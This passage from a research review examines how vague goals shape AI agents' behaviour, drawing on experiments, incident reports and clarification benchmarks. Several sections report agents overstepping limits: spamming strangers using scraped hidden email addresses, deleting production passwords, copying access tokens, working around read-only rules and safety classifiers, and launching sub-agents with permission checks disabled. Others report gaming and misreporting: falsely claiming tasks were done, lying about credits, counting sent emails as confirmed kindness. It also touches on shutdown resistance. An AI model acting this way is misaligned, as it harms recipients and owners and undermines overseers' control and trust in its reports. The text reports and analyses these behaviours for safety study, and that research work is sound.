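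Unclear instructions can also make self-preservation look more common than it is. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda's criticism that one reported case of agents resisting shutdown may have come from conflicting instructions. None of these experiments compared a vague goal with a precise one in the same setting, so they can't isolate the effect of vagueness.

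### The kindness week

The best-documented harm under a loose goal in the AI Village did not involve power-seeking. Ten agents began the kindness week on 22 December 2025, and an act counted only if its recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

The agents quickly settled on thank-you emails. AI Digest reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 to software developers. In one message, an agent announced that all nine of its "teammates" had received appreciation, although the goal was about humans. The agents also used spreadsheets for tracking and checked carefully that every email had gone out.

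By Christmas Day, the count had reached 157 acts, apparently for Haiku alone, and the agents together sent hundreds of emails. Yet AI Digest mentions only one confirmed positive response, from a woman who runs a chair-caning business, and only the act she responded to would have counted under the organiser's rule.

Opus found developers' email addresses by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which can reveal an address hidden on the user's profile. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the Village's logs to trace one email sent this way. On Christmas Day, Opus looked up Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on the internet. It spent several short sessions filling in the email form, praised Pike's career at length, and called the email "Act #3". When its Sent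 folder went from 58 to 59 messages, it declared the act complete and began choosing a fourth recipient.

In a post full of swearing on the social network Bluesky, Pike wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." He attacked the money and equipment spent on AI, and the machines that then thanked him for striving for simpler software.

Other recipients complained directly. The developer Dan Abramov told Opus that spamming people wasn't kindness and asked it to raise the matter with the whole Village. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied "Stop."

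On 26 December, the organisers banned the agents from emailing anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents started preparing contributions to open-source software instead, so the organisers banned unsolicited contributions and comments on GitHub too.

The agents then wrote a field guide to "pull-based, consent-centric kindness", meaning that people would ask for help before an agent offered it. The guide included appendices and a decision tree. GPT-5.1 described kindness that people can't refuse as "just pressure with a smile". After a member of the public suggested a place where people could request help, the agents built a web form with consent boxes within hours. They asked the organisers to approve it and spent the afternoon checking for a reply, but none came. The new approach was more considerate, though it apparently helped nobody that week.

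The organisers had seen a similar problem that autumn. Willison quotes their November post *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, which describes four Claude agents sending about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors, inventions or possibly lies. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, which kept many people from receiving them.

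Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, replied to Willison that the team should probably have changed the prompt when agents began emailing organisations during an earlier goal to reduce poverty. Willison argued more broadly that agents shouldn't contact strangers unless a human has decided that they should, and that this was a bigger problem than factual errors.

### Why the emails kept going out

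Emails were easy to write, and there was always another developer to thank. Each email immediately added to the count, but it took up the time of someone the agent couldn't observe. If 200 recipients each spent a minute on an email, they would lose more than three hours in total, and the agents' spreadsheets would not include any of that time.

Most recipients didn't reply, which could mean that they were pleased, annoyed or hadn't read the message. According to AI Digest's summary, the agents interpreted the silence optimistically. The organiser's rule should have prevented this, because it didn't count silence as confirmation. But the agents checked whether they had sent each email instead of whether the recipient appreciated it, so they removed the only feedback that could have led them to stop.

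This supports the prediction that agents inflate whatever they can count, though the instruction was to do as many acts as possible. Vagueness contributed, because "kindness" was left undefined and agents could choose an act that was easy to repeat. But it wasn't essential, since the poverty goal also led to mass emailing.

In September 2026, Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* published an unsolicited email from an agent with a very precise goal. The agent said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and had set up its own mail server. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents in a security evaluation, whose goal also wasn't vague, seemed motivated mainly to learn how they were scored.

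### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Agents behaved much worse in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a simulation by the company Emergence AI. It ran five copies of a town for fifteen days, with ten agents in each. Four towns used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had the same roles and rules in every town, with more than 120 tools and over 40 places to visit. They could pass laws if 70% of them agreed.

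Every agent's energy drained constantly, and an agent that ran out died. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. It could also ask for credits or steal them. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's blog post *Emergence World*, which describes one representative run of each town.

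| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all died within 7 days) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all died in about 4 days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

Grok's town had fewer crimes than Gemini's mainly because it ended sooner. Both towns averaged about 46 crimes a day. The total for the mixed town is less certain because the paper's counts for each agent add up to only 237.

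Claude's agents committed no crimes, but they weren't always honest about their credits. Akkil and colleagues used the town's records to confirm 18 cases in which an agent asked for a credit and claimed to have none while holding unspent credits. This was the most verified deceptions in any town, although a lie told to five agents counted five times.

The blog post also says that Claude agents in the mixed town "adopted coercive tactics", but the paper describes milder behavior. One of the two Claude agents made one threat and committed two thefts in 4,122 actions, all against a Gemini agent that had twice burned down its home. The other committed no violations. When Grok's agents lived with other models' agents, their violations fell from 4.6% of their actions to 0.4%.

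### Scarcity, and a tool for arson

All five towns began with the same scarcity, so scarcity alone can't explain why Gemini's agents committed hundreds of crimes and Claude's committed none. Scarcity may still have been necessary for some of the crimes. Rerunning Gemini's town with free energy could test this, but Akkil and colleagues haven't reported doing so.

Most of the crimes didn't bring in resources. In the paper's breakdown of the mixed town, only 24 of the 237 violations were thefts, and 55 were arson, which gave an agent neither energy nor credits. Most of the rest were punches.

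The prompt gave agents a different reason to punch. They had to maintain their "influence", and punching was listed as a way to raise it, along with writing good blog posts, hugging and intimidating, though the prompt added that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description called arson an extreme crime, to be used only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model could read that as a suggestion for how to play its role. The conflict mediator's role recommended "physical confrontations". Without these tools and hints, some of the crimes would have been impossible and others less likely.

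The towns are also a poor test of whether agents work out for themselves that survival is useful. The system prompt gave the agents the ultimate goal to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", so survival was already part of the goal. Even so, GPT-5-mini's agents didn't do enough to stay alive, and an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports that the makers think the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That doesn't fit Grok's town, where agents were punching each other within hours and five had committed violations by the end of the first day. Akkil and colleagues make no causal claims about the models. They also chose cheaper versions over each company's best, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

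### Wide permissions and loose instructions

Agents can also do harm by obeying the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, a shared chat and unrestricted command-line access to their own virtual machines. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and could edit their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

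They often succeeded. Agents followed orders from people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information, used up computing resources and reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. In one case, a researcher who wasn't the owner of an agent named Ash gave it a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After repeated pressure, it proposed resetting its local email account, asked the researcher to confirm, and went ahead. This cut off its access to email and damaged its owner's set-up.

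The study shows that such failures can happen, but it can't establish how often, because the testers were looking for them and had ignored the software's security advice. It also gives little sign of power-seeking. The agents could schedule their own work and had wide control of their machines, yet they rarely started anything on their own and usually waited for instructions even when told to act independently.

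An agent caused trouble without any attacker when the researchers told it to check its email and "respond when appropriate". It kept answering messages it had already answered because the instruction didn't specify when to stop. The researchers first asked it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually limited it to unread emails.

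## Do agents ask what was meant, or guess and carry on?

In ordinary work, people usually leave a goal vague by accident. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The assistant could have asked what the user meant. To test whether agents ask, researchers take a complete task, remove some details, and give the agent a way to ask for them.

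### How often agents ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 500 reports of faults in real software. GPT-4o shortened each report to a summary, cutting most of the error messages and code examples. It also played the user, using the full report to answer the models' questions. The models almost never asked anything unless the prompt mentioned questions. When required to ask questions, every model fixed significantly more faults. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

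A second experiment mixed full and shortened reports to see whether agents could tell which ones needed a question. One prompt said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and another said that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Shortened reports with no question ("can ask" → "critical") | Full reports with a needless question ("can ask" → "critical") |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% → 18% | 8% → 3% |
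| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% → 10% | 0% → 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% → 6% | 46% → 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

The stronger wording made Claude Sonnet 4 better at recognising missing information. It mostly made Llama ask about everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

Later studies used newer models and harder gaps. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted one or two details from each task and kept a selection of the edited tasks, including many that agents consistently failed without the missing details. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps in each task, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork. Their agents were told to question a simulated client first, then built the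 software without further help.

| Study, task and model | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions possible | All details given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu: using online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 100% |
| Pu: repairing code, GPT-5.2 | 69% | 91% | 88% |
| Trinh: querying databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 39% | 91% |
| Trinh: repairing code, GPT-5.4 | near 0% | 1% | 67% |
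| Li: building software, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li: building software, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

In the first four rows, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so the studies aren't directly comparable. Pu and colleagues also chose tasks that leading models could already solve with full instructions, which explains the 100%.

The scores in Trinh and colleagues' study are low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of spotting each of four gaps would spot all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Most of the gaps also appeared only after work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

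How often agents ask also depends on the kind of work. In Pu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of attempts at tasks with online tools but only 11% of attempts at code repair, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked about code.

GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, had the best score in Li and colleagues' study but still failed 33 of the 100 jobs. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. These users left out requirements mainly when they wanted information, and on those tasks GPT-6 Astra asked a question 23% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 12%, and no other model more than 5%. Only 24% of all the questions concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said.

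An agent can also state an assumption and continue, which lets the user correct it without holding up the work. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies this separately from asking and from showing no sign of noticing the gap in the request. *AgentHabit* (2026) reports that the larger GPT and Claude models tend to state their assumptions on everyday tasks, while Qwen and Google models often fill gaps without saying so.

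### Why guessing is the default

Benchmarks and training tasks usually come with complete instructions, and graders check only the finished work. As Trinh and colleagues point out, an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement therefore gets the same score as one that asks about it.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of guessing a missing detail correctly, and nobody is available to answer questions. If a correct result earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and stopping to ask earns 0. If a wrong result lost 1 point instead, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so stopping would be better. Training with the first scoring rule would therefore teach an agent to guess. In many real settings there is also nobody to ask, for example when an agent runs overnight.

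Trinh and colleagues tested whether a different reward would change this. They trained Qwen3 32B with 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it found. Even without the final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward if its chance p of being relevant satisfies 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/4. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on databases also helped with code, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something general about when to ask.

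An agent may notice that something is missing and still carry on. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. This resembles the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues found when models chose between buttons.

### Doing more than the user asked

An agent that guesses about its task may also guess what it is allowed to do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four deleted the passwords.

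Agents sometimes do unwanted work when the user has only asked a question. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each off partway, and had another model continue by playing a user who asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. These counts may overstate the problem, because they include edits to comments and notes that a human reviewer considered harmless.

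Developers have seen similar behaviour in real use. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, reports "excessive proactiveness" when the model runs into minor problems or ambiguous intent, and suspects that training on long tasks is the cause. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the rates remained low. Lim and Neo cite a case in which a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol only to keep a job running, and the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart the job.

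Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

Newer models have mostly, though not consistently, become less reckless. Anthropic reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer, then a substantial reduction in reckless and destructive actions with Claude Opus 4.8. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, failure rates on a test of destructive actions in live systems were 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

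### Which changes have researchers tested?

Several experiments changed what the user said, what the project's rules said, or how the scaffold handled permissions.

| Change | What the researchers measured | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt states what the agent may touch | Runs with an out-of-scope action, three models in Claude Code | 16–21% | 0–4% |
| A project rule forbids editing read-only files | Sessions in which the agent got around the protection, three models | 87–94 of 100 | 0, 0 and 13 of 100 |
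| The scaffold asks before continuing | Runs with an out-of-scope action, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.7% (Claude Code) | 1.1% (OpenHands) |
| The user wants to review first, instead of telling the agent to act | Action tasks on which agents asked a question, *PersonaCUABench* | 16% | 78% |

The first result comes from 76 pairs of tasks in which Qu and colleagues varied only whether the agent was told its permissions. They consider such statements a flaw in a safety test because the agent no longer has to work out its limits, but that is an advantage for a user who wants to avoid damage. The benefit may be smaller on average, though. In a larger set of tasks that also varied in prompt style, files and other features, the effect with one model fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

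Agents can break explicit rules too. In the second row, from Lim and Neo, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped bypassing the protection, but Kimi K3 bypassed it in 13 sessions. In one run, it acknowledged the rule and continued, "I'm told not to modify it, I need to work around it."

The largest difference in Qu and colleagues' main results is between scaffolds, but Claude Code and OpenHands differ in more than whether they ask. A fairer test would switch the confirmation step on and off in a single scaffold. A step the scaffold enforces also has an advantage over a written rule because it doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

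The Village provides less formal evidence about limiting contact with outsiders. After the kindness week, its agents were banned from sending unsolicited email, but they contacted people through GitHub instead. It therefore seems safer to tell agents what effect to avoid, such as contacting strangers, than to rule out one channel.

There seem to be no published controlled tests of naming the people a task might affect, or of adding a stopping point to a loose goal. The closest evidence for a stopping point is in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026). *Ask, Relax, or Act?* reports that GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 51% to 94% when the instructions spelled out what a response had to contain. Much of the earlier shortfall came from responses that chose the right kind of action but left out required content.

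### Rewriting "improve our documentation"

Suppose a small software company tells an agent to "improve our documentation". The agent could correct one confusing page, write 1,000 new ones, or redesign the website. Each clause in the table removes some of the readings the company doesn't want.

| Added clause | Unwanted readings it removes |
|---|---|
| "Correct the installation guide for people who have never used our program." | Writing about every feature, or rewriting the guide for experts |
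| "Stop when every command in the guide works on a new computer." | Adding pages or polishing sentences for as long as the run lasts |
| "Edit only files in the guide's folder." | Changing the program to match the guide |
| "Leave the result as a draft, and don't contact anyone except me." | Publishing mistakes, or emailing customers for their opinions |
| "Ask me before deleting or renaming a page, because customers link to them." | Removing old pages that people still use |
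| "If the guide and the program disagree, ask me which is right. For smaller doubts, write down your assumption and continue." | Silently choosing the wrong one, or asking about every detail |

The first clause probably matters most, because an agent can satisfy "improve" by adding almost anything. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to make confident mistakes, whereas deleting the detail altogether sometimes made the missing information easier to notice.

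The agent could still reach the stopping point by deleting the commands that fail, so that every remaining command works. Adding "and the reader can then start the program" closes this loophole by stating what the guide is for. The company may not find other loopholes until it reads the draft, which is another reason to forbid publishing.

### The cost of questions and tight wording

Asking questions takes time. Claude Sonnet 4's average run grew from 65 steps to 75 when it could ask about the shortened fault reports. Pu and colleagues measured the trade-off by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same set of tasks with different descriptions of its user. Without asking questions, it passed 39.3% of the checks on its work.

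| What the prompt said about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Busy, but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy, so interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

An agent told not to disturb the user asked fewer than half as many questions but kept about two-thirds of the benefit of asking. This may be a good trade-off for someone supervising many agents, though not if the extra mistakes are serious.

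*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also found that timing matters. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, while information about inputs, such as which file to use, stayed useful until about halfway. Agents that got clarification after the midpoint did worse than if they had never asked. An agent should therefore settle the purpose of the guide before editing, but it can ask about a particular file when it finds a problem there.

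Tight wording can also hold back a capable agent. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays advice to Claude Fable 5 users that prompts for older models are often too prescriptive, and that they should give the model success criteria to check its work against. A strict stopping point restricts an agent more than limits on deleting files or contacting people, which leave it free to read and experiment. On Cloos and colleagues' island, the newcomer that discovered how to make cubes did so only after it had stopped working on its goal.
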